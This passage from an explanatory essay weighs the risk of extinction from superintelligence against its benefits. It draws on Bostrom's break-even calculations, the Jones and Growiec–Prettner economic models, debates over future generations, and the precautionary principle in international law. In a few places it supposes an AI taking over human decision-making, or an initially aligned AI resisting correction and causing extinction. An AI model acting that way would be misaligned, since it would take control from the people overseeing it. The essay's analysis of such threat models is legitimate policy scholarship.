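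Bostrom replies that people get less from each extra year the more years they already have, and that a model can include this. He uses a typical curvature from health economics, 0.26, which makes a life of *L* years worth *L* to the power of 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so people should refuse the coin flip.

This accounts for the example. Someone with these preferences would refuse a 50% risk of death for a doubled life, though they would accept a 39% risk. But the break-even risk for 1,400 years of life falls only from 97% to 93%.

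Discounting the future has a much larger effect. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as a year of life now. The 1,400 years then count as about 33, and the 40 years as about 18. The table applies Bostrom's curvature and discount rate to his two cases. Only the top row gives his published figures, and the rest follow from his formulas.

| How years of life count | Success means 1,400 years | Success means 60 years |
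|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 33% |
| Extra years count for less (curvature 0.26) | 93% | 26% |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 44% | 15% |
| Both | 35% | 11% |

His published results are consistent with the 44% figure. When he assumes that the discount rate is 3% and that AI cannot be made safer, launching is best at a 20% risk and never launching is best at 50%. With discounting, extending an already very long life adds little value, so even immortality would raise the break-even risk only from 44% to 45%. Many philosophers think people should not care less about a year because it comes later, and for anyone who agrees, only the top two rows apply.

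A stronger version of the objection is that life is like a cup that is full after about 70 good years, so more years add little. Bostrom thinks people believe this only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence would remove. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

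The study is decent evidence that old people want to go on living, but it also counts against the assumption that life after superintelligence would be two or ten times as good. A patient who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health values a year in excellent health at most 9% more than a year in their current health. Wealth and new experiences might add to that, but better health alone would not double the value of a year for most of these patients.

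Another commenter pointed out that hardly any society treats much longer life as a goal, and that many people look down on the wish for it. Perhaps they would change their minds if someone offered them the treatment. For a person who really gives no weight to living longer, most of the remaining benefit is the wealth that superintelligence might bring.

### When the prize is wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year carries a probability *δ* of extinction. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e<sup>*gT*</sup>, and the chance that humanity is still alive is e<sup>−*δT*</sup>. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume *c* forever.

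Let *u*(*c*) be the satisfaction, or utility, that a person gets from consuming *c*, and let *u*′(*c*) be the utility of one extra dollar. One more year of AI costs *δ* × *u*(*c*), the chance of losing everything multiplied by what there is to lose. It gains *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), the extra dollars multiplied by what each is worth. People should stop when the cost catches up with the gain, which happens when

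*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*))

*v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones derives it from how Americans value safety. A typical figure for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v*(*c*) is about 6.

He assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, a very generous figure, and that the risk of extinction is 1% a year, so *g*/*δ* is 10. Since *v* is only 6, people should start using the AI. They should stop once they are rich enough that *v* reaches 10, meaning a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer.

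With a risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling someone's income adds the same amount of satisfaction however rich they are. If today's consumption is set to 1, *v* equals 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, meaning people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 67%. So people with this risk aversion should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

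With a risk aversion of 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. People should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk of extinction.

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is below 6, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever their level of risk aversion. Under logarithmic utility, this change reduces the optimal period of explosive growth from 40 years to zero. Jones says he made up both yearly risks.

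Launching a superintelligence may be more like a single gamble than a yearly one, and Jones's numbers also give a limit for that case. With a risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. Utility is therefore 6 today, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7. Because people already have six-sevenths of the maximum utility, no amount of wealth could justify a risk of extinction above 1 − 6/7, or about 14%.

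Jones gets half of that, 7.1%, because he also allows for ordinary growth of 2% a year, which would deliver part of the last seventh without AI. His results for a single gamble follow.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

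If risk aversion is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility, which assumes a risk aversion of 1, when the stakes are this high.

### Why longer life escapes the limit

For cautious people, the acceptable risk is much higher in the last column of the table than in the other two. When AI also halves the death rate, a person with a risk aversion of 2 should accept a 29% risk instead of 4.9%.

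The ceiling limits how good money can make a single year, not the number of years. Someone who already has every comfort gains almost nothing from another million dollars, but another year of life still brings a whole year's satisfaction. Jones notes that lower mortality is measured in the same units as extinction risk, since both concern the chance of dying.

Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones also discounts the future at 1% a year, so a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years before the change and 1/(0.01 + 0.005) ≈ 67 after it. The break-even risk from longer life alone is 1 − 50/67, or 25%, which is most of the 29%. For longevity, Jones uses the same calculation as Bostrom, but with a smaller gain in lifespan and a discount rate.

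### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get a far lower figure. They study transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people. In their view, growth can explode only if such an AI also takes over the important decisions, because slow human decisions would hold it back. Without a takeover, consumption grows at 1.75% a year. With one, it grows at between 5% and 40% a year if the AI's goals fit human flourishing, and everyone dies at once if they don't. They calculate the chance of misaligned goals at which a planner who wants the best for humanity would be indifferent between allowing the takeover and preventing it.

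In their preferred case, growth is 30%, the discount rate is 3% and risk aversion is 1.5, which gives a break-even risk of 0.28%. With the same growth and discount rate, the break-even risk is 45% under logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2.

They also consider disasters that come later:

- If extinction is certain to follow the takeover eventually, the planner should build only if it is at least 196 years away.
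- If an AI that starts out well might resist correction and cause extinction after 50 years, the planner should accept a chance of up to 1.2%.
- If the danger keeps growing as people get richer, the planner should never build.

The 0.28% is so much lower than Jones's figures mainly because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on a year of life. They set utility to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, that makes one year of life worth about $17 million, more than the $10 million Jones uses for a whole life. Using Jones's 6 in their comparison, with everything else unchanged, raises the break-even risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

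They also leave out longer life. They accept that an AI which reduced other dangers would be more attractive, but reply that the risk of extinction from asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war is tiny compared with the risk from AI. That may be true, but the reply doesn't address the 63 million ordinary deaths a year that Bostrom hopes to prevent. So 0.28% is a poor guide to the risk worth taking. The paper is more convincing when it shows how much the result depends on risk aversion, since raising that from 1 to 1.5 cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of 160.

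Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether people's caution about money carries over to extinction. One reason to be more cautious about extinction than about one's own death is that extinction leaves nobody to have children and carry on. Yet these models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Jones says that many people feel otherwise, and that following their instinct could lower his figures.

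A commenter used the same feature to object to Bostrom's simplest model, in which a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom answered that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out.

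### Paying for better odds

People can use a break-even risk to decide whether to take a gamble at given odds, but they still have reason to improve those odds. For example, a patient who would accept a 30% risk of dying in surgery will still look for a better surgeon.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates the value of lowering that risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) each year. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even without counting the benefits to future generations. One percent of American GDP was about $270 billion in 2023.

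Jones calculates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think advanced AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade.

Growiec and Prettner go much further. Even with logarithmic utility, they find that it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The figure is so high because survivors in their model would grow 30% richer each year. For comparison, they cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic AI risk.

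Jones acknowledges that how much to spend on safety research depends on whether the money makes AI safer. Still, the case for spending is much stronger than the case for any particular break-even risk, because a person who would build at a 30% risk and a person who would refuse at 3% both gain if research halves the danger.

### Which assumptions decide the matter

Estimates disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how much longer people would live and how fast extra money or extra years lose their value. If superintelligence would stop ageing, the break-even risk is between 35% and 97%, depending on how much weight people give to distant years. If it would add 20 years of life, the range is 11% to 33%. If it would bring only wealth, a person with a risk aversion of 2 or more should never accept a risk above 14%, and Jones's own figures are all below 8%.

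People then have to compare these thresholds with an estimate of the actual risk, and the estimates vary as much as the thresholds. Growiec and Prettner list figures from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, for Yudkowsky. LeCun's estimate would justify building under every assumption above except an extremely cautious one. Yudkowsky's would rule it out in nearly every case, although Bostrom's simplest calculation would still favor building at exactly 95%.

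The assumptions matter most to people with intermediate estimates of the risk. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% is too high to accept if wealth is the only benefit, at least for someone with a risk aversion of 2 who expects ordinary growth to continue, but it is low enough if superintelligence would stop ageing. For anyone who shares his estimate, the decision therefore depends less on economics than on whether superintelligence could keep people alive for centuries, and on how much they would want it to.

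The decision also requires an estimate of the chance of extinction *if* somebody builds a dangerous AI. Many published figures instead give the chance that AI causes extinction by some date, which includes the chance that nobody builds one. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 50% chance that it then takes over, a 50% chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and a 50% chance that they go wrong later if they start out right. The overall risk is 19%. If somebody decides to build, the first 50% becomes 100% and the risk doubles to 37.5%. Under Jones's assumptions of 10% growth, a halved death rate and a risk aversion of 2, the break-even risk is 29%, so a person who used the 19% figure would build when they should have refused.

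## Present people or future generations

Most of the break-even risks above are based on extinction killing the 8.2 billion people now alive, with no value given to anyone who would have been born later. That is the right way to count on a *person-affecting view*, where a choice is good or bad only through its effects on people who exist now. On an *impersonal view*, the lives of people who may or may not come to exist also count. There could be so many of them that someone who would otherwise launch superintelligence today at a 30% risk might have reason to wait centuries to make it slightly safer.

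### Why a small risk can outweigh a long delay

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the classic statement of the impersonal case, starts out like an argument for hurrying. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilization could use to support happy lives, so every year before people settle space wastes some of it. He estimates the waste for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

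1. The supercluster has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars.
2. With very advanced technology, the resources around one star could power 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations per second.
3. A human brain performs at most about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, so each star could run 10<sup>25</sup> simulated people.
4. The whole supercluster could therefore run 10<sup>38</sup> people at once.

If each simulated person lived for a century, a century's delay would lose 10<sup>38</sup> lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10<sup>29</sup> per second. He gives a lower estimate for readers who doubt that simulated people are possible. If 10<sup>10</sup> biological humans lived around each star, the supercluster would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people, and each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion lives.

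Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny share of the future that extinction would eliminate entirely. If people could use the supercluster for a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should put safety far ahead of speed. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste*, the phrase originally meant the loss from delay, although many later writers use it for the loss from extinction.

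On the lower estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion would be worth 10 billion lives, more than are alive today. This depends on counting distant lives at close to full value. Bostrom thinks the argument could still hold with some discounting, but it wouldn't hold with much. At the 3% a year used in the previous section, 10<sup>23</sup> people living 2,000 years from now would count for less than one person today.

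### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom's 2026 paper mostly addresses a different question from his 2003 paper, although the two appear to conflict because many of his later models favor launching soon despite a substantial risk of extinction. He had already sketched the later question in 2003. If nobody now alive would live to enjoy a settled galaxy, he wrote, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That loss would be very bad, in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, but it wouldn't override everything else.

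He also thought it would be overconfident to assign less than about a 1% chance to some living people benefiting, and the benefit could be billions of years of experience. People who hold a person-affecting view should then care about speed as well as safety, because a cure for ageing that arrives in 200 years helps nobody alive today. The 2026 paper quantifies this tradeoff.

In a note at the top of the 2026 paper, Bostrom says he had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it for future work, "which might never get done". He warns that finding the best timeline overall would mean considering factors he leaves out. When readers objected, he said the person-affecting view might be one "component in a more plausible complex view". So the paper isn't his overall recommendation, although a slogan like "swift to harbor, slow to berth" makes it easy to mistake for one.

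### Would AI successors count?

Matthew Barnett, who favors accelerating AI, argues that the astronomical estimates of future lives lost to extinction don't apply to extinction caused by AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave Earth without intelligent life for good, but an AI that did so would still exist and could build a civilization and settle the galaxy. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the 8 billion people who died, but the universe might still have its 10<sup>23</sup> future lives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes the end of the human species from the loss of its future potential.

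If Barnett is right, the deaths AI might cause have to be weighed against the deaths it might prevent. He would delay AI by a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to lower it by one. The earlier worked example supports both judgments. Lowering the risk by ten points would prevent 820 million expected deaths, far more than the 34 million from a one-year delay. Lowering it by one point would prevent 82 million, far fewer than the 314 million from a ten-year delay.

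The usual reply is that AI systems might not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them would be worthless. Barnett finds this confused, because he sees no reason why only biological brains could produce moral value. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Barnett's post, worries that even if the 10<sup>23</sup> successors had experiences, those experiences might be horrible, or the AI might use most of the galaxy's resources for things that benefit nobody.

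Nobody can settle this at present, but the objection depends on a surprisingly strong assumption. Suppose that, on average, a future run by AI would be 90% as valuable as one run by people. Human extinction would then forfeit a tenth of the future's value, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a million years of delay instead of 10 million. Even if the AI future were 99.99% as valuable, the same reduction would justify a thousand years of delay.

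The objection succeeds only if AI successors would be about as valuable as people, or more valuable. Perhaps they would be. But if they were more valuable, an impersonal view would recommend letting them replace us, and anyone who finds that unacceptable doesn't hold a purely impersonal view.

### Predicting the next million years

Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a delay over such long periods. Housing experts disagree about what a policy will do in 20 or 30 years, and nobody would accept a devastating war because of calculations about the next billion years. He thinks supporters of delay have to show that it would permanently improve the future, not merely postpone a transition to AI that was coming anyway.

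The long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of housing, because extinction is permanent. A commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper notes that if a country's whole population dies, the country will still not exist in a thousand years. Guthmann adds that an observer 5 million years ago could not have foreseen much about human history, but might have guessed that humans would dominate chimpanzees.

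These replies are good as far as extinction is concerned, but they don't show that delaying AI would make extinction less likely. Barnett thinks it would not. Planes, cars and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and he expects the same of AI. But this process can't work for an accident that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

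A delay could also make extinction more likely by prolonging other dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a civilization whose technology endangers it, and find that faster progress usually lowers the chance that it ever destroys itself. The civilization spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and it gets rich sooner, which makes it willing to sacrifice more for safety. But they model progress across the whole economy, and their result can fail if policy is bad enough. A race to superintelligence speeds up one unusually dangerous technology, so their model only weakly supports such a race.

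*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* raises a similar concern about the years just before superintelligence, when engineered pandemics and war between great powers may be unusually likely. It still finds that the future is most valuable if superintelligence arrives neither very soon nor very late.

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years therefore applies only if the delay carries no other risk of extinction. If other causes carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and superintelligence would have removed that risk, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, which cancels a one-point reduction in the risk of extinction from AI.

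### Never building as an existential loss

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent ban on superintelligence could do the second. If people could never settle space without superintelligence, the population would stay near 10<sup>10</sup> when it could have been 10<sup>23</sup>, and humanity would realize one ten-trillionth of its potential. From an impersonal perspective, that is almost as bad as extinction.

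An impersonal view supports caution only because we could wait and build superintelligence later. If the only options were to build it now or never, this view would favor building it at almost any risk short of certain extinction. The break-even risk would be even higher than the 97% that Bostrom calculates for people now alive.

Supporters of a ban have two good replies. First, a ban would have to last practically forever to do this much damage, because even a 10,000-year wait would use up only 0.001% of a billion-year future. Second, people might reach other stars through ordinary science, without superintelligence, and the lower estimate of 10<sup>23</sup> assumes only biological humans.

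A temporary ban could last forever by accident. Bostrom compares the danger to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait. Something similar could happen even if everyone is consistent, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will always have a personal reason to delay the launch for a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about a single international body with wide discretion over timing. On the impersonal view, a reliable way to end the ban matters much more than an early end date.

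### Ending humanity without killing anyone

The person-affecting view also has awkward consequences. *Against Person-Affecting Views* (2009) describes a case in which everyone alive is sterilized. Nobody is killed, people go on with their lives, and humanity ends when the last person dies of old age. Most people are unhappy about this, and on a strict person-affecting view their unhappiness is the only thing wrong. A commenter on Bostrom's paper was confident that practically any politician would call universal infertility an extreme catastrophe, even if everyone now alive stayed happy.

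There are still serious reasons to hold the view. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, compares failing to rescue a drowning stranger with failing to create happy people. Only the stranger has a complaint, since the happy people never exist. Declining to create someone therefore looks like what *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* calls a victimless crime. But those lives could contain the same joy, knowledge and love that make our own worth living.

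The view is also hard to apply to anyone born after the decision. Large decisions change who meets whom and when they conceive, so a world that builds superintelligence now will soon contain different people from a world that waits. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* combines two common assumptions: that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing. Together they imply that creating miserable people isn't bad. Anyone who accepted both could not object to a superintelligence that treated everyone now alive well and everyone born later terribly.

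Pummer's version may avoid this problem. He asks whether any particular person would have a self-interested objection to an act, and a miserable person presumably would. But his version still gives no weight to the happy lives that extinction would prevent.

The commenter who brought up universal infertility also argued that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations looking only at their own interests should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. If they had, humanity might well have died out long ago.

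### What living people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects more directly that living people care about what happens after they die. In *Full speed ahead!*, he criticizes Bostrom for counting people's well-being while mostly ignoring their preferences, and notes that the analysis leaves out his own concern for future generations. He also faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom says he is exploring only one perspective, but Häggström calls this statement "a kind of deniability clause" and insists that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he postpones.

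Bostrom answered similar criticisms from other readers. He argued that philosophers learn something by working out what follows from one position at a time, as he had done with the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also said that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because people worried about their children should prefer a later launch and people worried about their parents an earlier one. He said the wish that the world not end belonged in the impersonal analysis, which he had set aside.

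The first reply is fair. The second works for living relatives but not for unborn great-grandchildren, who have no ageing parents alive today whose interests would count on the other side. The third is weak. If people alive now want humanity to continue, extinction frustrates that preference, so a person-affecting analysis that counts preferences should include it.

The commenters disagreed about how much people care about humanity's survival. One cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Another pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on amenities for the present population. The evidence suggests that people do care about humanity's survival, but far less than impersonal arithmetic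 would require.

Häggström dislikes taking that arithmetic literally too. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians using this claim to guide policy, and he now says the same, even more strongly, about the 2026 paper.

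### Deciding without settling the question

Someone unsure between the two views could weight each one's estimate by how likely it is to be right. In practice, the impersonal view then determines the decision. Even if it has only a 1% chance of being right, its 10<sup>23</sup> future lives still count as 10<sup>21</sup>, far more than the 8 billion people alive today.

Bostrom suggests treating the person-affecting view as "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". In a moral parliament, each view gets delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems, regardless of how much is at stake according to that view, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

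The two caucuses could probably reach a deal, because they want different things. Person-affecting delegates want people now alive to survive long enough to benefit from superintelligence. Impersonal delegates want a low risk of extinction and no permanent ban, and they care very little about speed. They might agree to wait for years or a few decades, spend heavily on AI safety, and fund research on ageing and brain preservation so that fewer people are lost in the meantime. The parliament alone doesn't determine how long to wait, which depends on how the seats are divided and the rules for bargaining.

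A simpler approach is to put a limited value on humanity's survival and add it to the break-even calculation. Suppose each person values it at *H* years of their own life, and it is equally secure with a safe superintelligence or with none. The break-even risk becomes

*p*\* = (*S* − *N*) / (*S* + *H*)

where *S* and *N* are a person's remaining years with a successful superintelligence and without one. The table applies this to Bostrom's cases, taking *N* as 40 years.

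| Value of humanity's survival to each person | Success means 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | Success means 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| As much as the rest of their life | 94% | 28% | 20% |
| Ten times as much | 76% | 7% | 4% |

Caring about humanity's survival makes only a moderate difference to how much risk people should accept if they expect to gain 1,400 years of life and value distant years as much as near ones, but a large difference if they discount distant years or expect to gain less. In either of those cases, someone who cares ten times as much about humanity's survival as about the rest of their own life should refuse a 10% risk, provided that a ban on superintelligence would not itself threaten humanity's future.

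Giving weight to both present people and future generations also favors waiting longer. One commenter reran Bostrom's timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In a case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people should wait 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to give up the 10% should wait 11 years, which gives them 1,008. The longer wait would cut the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%. But the loss would be uneven, because at the model's death rate about a quarter of the people now alive would die during those 11 years.

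## What the precautionary principle requires

Every calculation so far needs a probability of catastrophe, and published estimates run from below 0.01% to above 95%. Governments have faced similar gaps in knowledge about chemicals, fisheries and the climate, and since the 1980s many have adopted the precautionary principle in response. The principle has several versions. Under some, uncertainty about a serious harm does not excuse inaction, and under others it requires action.

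Each version of the precautionary principle specifies how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what people must then do. Versions that sound alike can lead to very different conclusions about superintelligence.

### From a reason to regulate to a ban

In 1992, governments agreed in Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* that when damage could be serious or irreversible, a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify putting off preventive action that is cost-effective. This is the weak form of the principle, which only rules out using uncertainty to justify delay. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) defines a strong form, in which uncertainty is itself a reason to act. If people cannot rule out serious harm, they must take serious measures to prevent it.

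The *Wingspread Statement*, written at a 1998 conference, added a burden of proof to the principle and put it on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The strictest wording is in the World Charter for Nature (1982), in which the United Nations General Assembly declared that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

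| Version | What triggers it | What follows for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| *Rio Declaration* | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | A reason to regulate |
| *Wingspread Statement* | A threat to health or the environment | No building until the developer proves its case |
| World Charter for Nature | Effects that nobody fully understands | A ban |

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a government can't refuse to regulate superintelligence merely because nobody has proved it dangerous, but it doesn't have to ban it. The principle calls for cost-effective measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) explains that a cost-effective measure is one that achieves its aim at the lowest cost, which is a different test from weighing costs against benefits. A ban would pass if no less costly measure made people equally safe. The principle doesn't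 specify how safe people ought to be.

The Wingspread wording is close to the burden-of-proof rule in the argument for abstaining. Together with the claim that no one has proved superintelligence safe, it implies a ban on building it. The ban is permanent in practice if proof means a mathematical guarantee, but it could be lifted if broad scientific agreement is enough.

Drug companies already bear a similar burden of proof. Insilico, for example, has to show that its drug rentosertib works before selling it. But regulators let the company gather that evidence by giving the drug to a few hundred volunteers, and nobody can test a superintelligence on a group that small without exposing the rest of the world to it.

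The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the relevant information. Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice made this argument about French nuclear tests in 1995. It is a good reason to make AI companies disclose what they know, but a weaker reason to demand proof of safety from them, because they don't have that proof either.

The World Charter's wording is too strict. Nobody fully understands the AI models people use today, so the rule would ban those too, along with most new medicines.

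### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Huw Price argues that the evidence needed to take a risk seriously should fall as the possible harm grows. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Price says that wrongly ignoring such a risk would be vastly worse than wrongly worrying about it, so people who want to set the worry aside should carry the heavier burden of proof. Criminal courts also set unequal burdens, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

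His cautionary example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals warned that the cold made launching too dangerous, but managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency estimated the real rate at about 1 in 100.

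This is convincing as a rule about which risks deserve attention. Leading AI researchers have warned of extinction, and a journal editor would need very strong evidence to dismiss their warnings. But Price wants responsible governance and a research community that studies near-term and long-term risks together. He doesn't argue for a ban, and someone who takes a risk seriously and investigates it may still decide to accept it.

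Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. No developer could show that a superintelligence met that standard, so requiring them to do so before building one would amount to a ban.

It would also be a strange condition, because a 1-in-10-million chance of extinction amounts to 820 expected deaths among people now alive, while delaying a safe superintelligence by a year leads to about 34 million in the earlier worked example. Airlines can aim for such a low accident rate because extra safety costs them relatively little and they can learn from past crashes. Someone might still accept Price's figure, but their case would depend on giving great weight to future generations.

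### What international law requires

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause extinction. They first claim that precaution has become a general principle of international law, which covers public health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment. They then cite the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those from private companies.

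A threat need not be imminent or certain to trigger this duty. In a 2022 case against Australia, the UN's Human Rights Committee considered deaths that rising seas might cause 10 to 15 years later. A state can also be responsible for harm that starts on its territory and affects people abroad. This matters for a technology that a few countries are building and that could kill people in every country.

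The argument is weakest where it extends precaution to AI. The same committee endorsed precaution for environmental degradation and climate change, not for technology in general. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice found that precaution guides what states must do to prevent significant environmental harm. According to the legal site Völkerrechtsblog, the court also held that states must take more care as the possible harm becomes more likely and more serious. These findings support Druzin and colleagues only by analogy, since neither was about AI.

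Even if they are right, the duty they describe is to assess the danger, cooperate with other states, and set up rules for licensing, security and supervision. They leave the form of regulation open. They would like developers to prove that their products are safe before selling them, but they concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks enough international support to be law. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to interpret the treaty at issue as reversing the burden of proof.

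The law permits more precaution than it requires, however. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that banned superintelligence could cite precaution to defend the ban, even though no court would order one.

Existing AI rules are milder still. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explicitly recognizes both the precautionary principle and a principle of proportionality. Companies that sign it commit to deciding whether a model's large-scale risks are acceptable before putting the model on the market. If they are not, the companies must reduce the risks and assess the model again. This places a burden on developers, but they only have to show that the risk is acceptable, and they propose the initial definition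 of "acceptable".

### When every option might be disastrous

Cass Sunstein criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005) for "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Building superintelligence might kill everyone. Banning it might also lead to a huge number of deaths, about 314 million in the worked example if a safe superintelligence arrives ten years late. Nobody can rule out either harm, so a rule against risking serious harm forbids both building superintelligence and banning it, as well as delaying it or developing only narrow AI.

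Supporters can reply that the principle should apply only to the worst harms. Sunstein himself proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks that nobody can assign probabilities to, and he thought a large margin of safety made sense for them. Stephen Gardiner's version, based on John Rawls's work, and Sunstein's 2024 article restrict precaution in a related way.

Limiting the principle to extinction and similarly permanent losses does break the tie between building and waiting. The principle then forbids building, which could cause extinction. It allows waiting because deaths from ageing are terrible, but humanity survives them. It might also forbid a *permanent* ban, if that would stop humanity from ever reaching most of its potential. This version therefore supports a conditional prohibition.

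The precautionary argument works only if waiting is safe. At the 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers assumed earlier, a 50-year ban carries about a 5% risk of extinction. Building superintelligence and banning it then both carry a risk of extinction, and the only way to choose is to compare the two risks. People who turned to precaution because they had no probabilities would need them to make that comparison.

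Others reply that precautions must be proportionate to the danger. The philosopher Christian Munthe reports wide agreement among specialists that a workable principle has to consider every option, including the status quo, and count the downsides of precautions. Such a principle avoids paralysis but leaves open how much weight each side should get. European courts have given health priority over economic interests. That priority settles many disputes about chemicals but little here, because the largest loss from forgoing superintelligence is also a loss to health.

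### Is precaution irrational?

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson published two proofs that formal versions of the precautionary principle contradict other reasonable rules of choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) restates both and shows that they need fewer assumptions than Peterson used.

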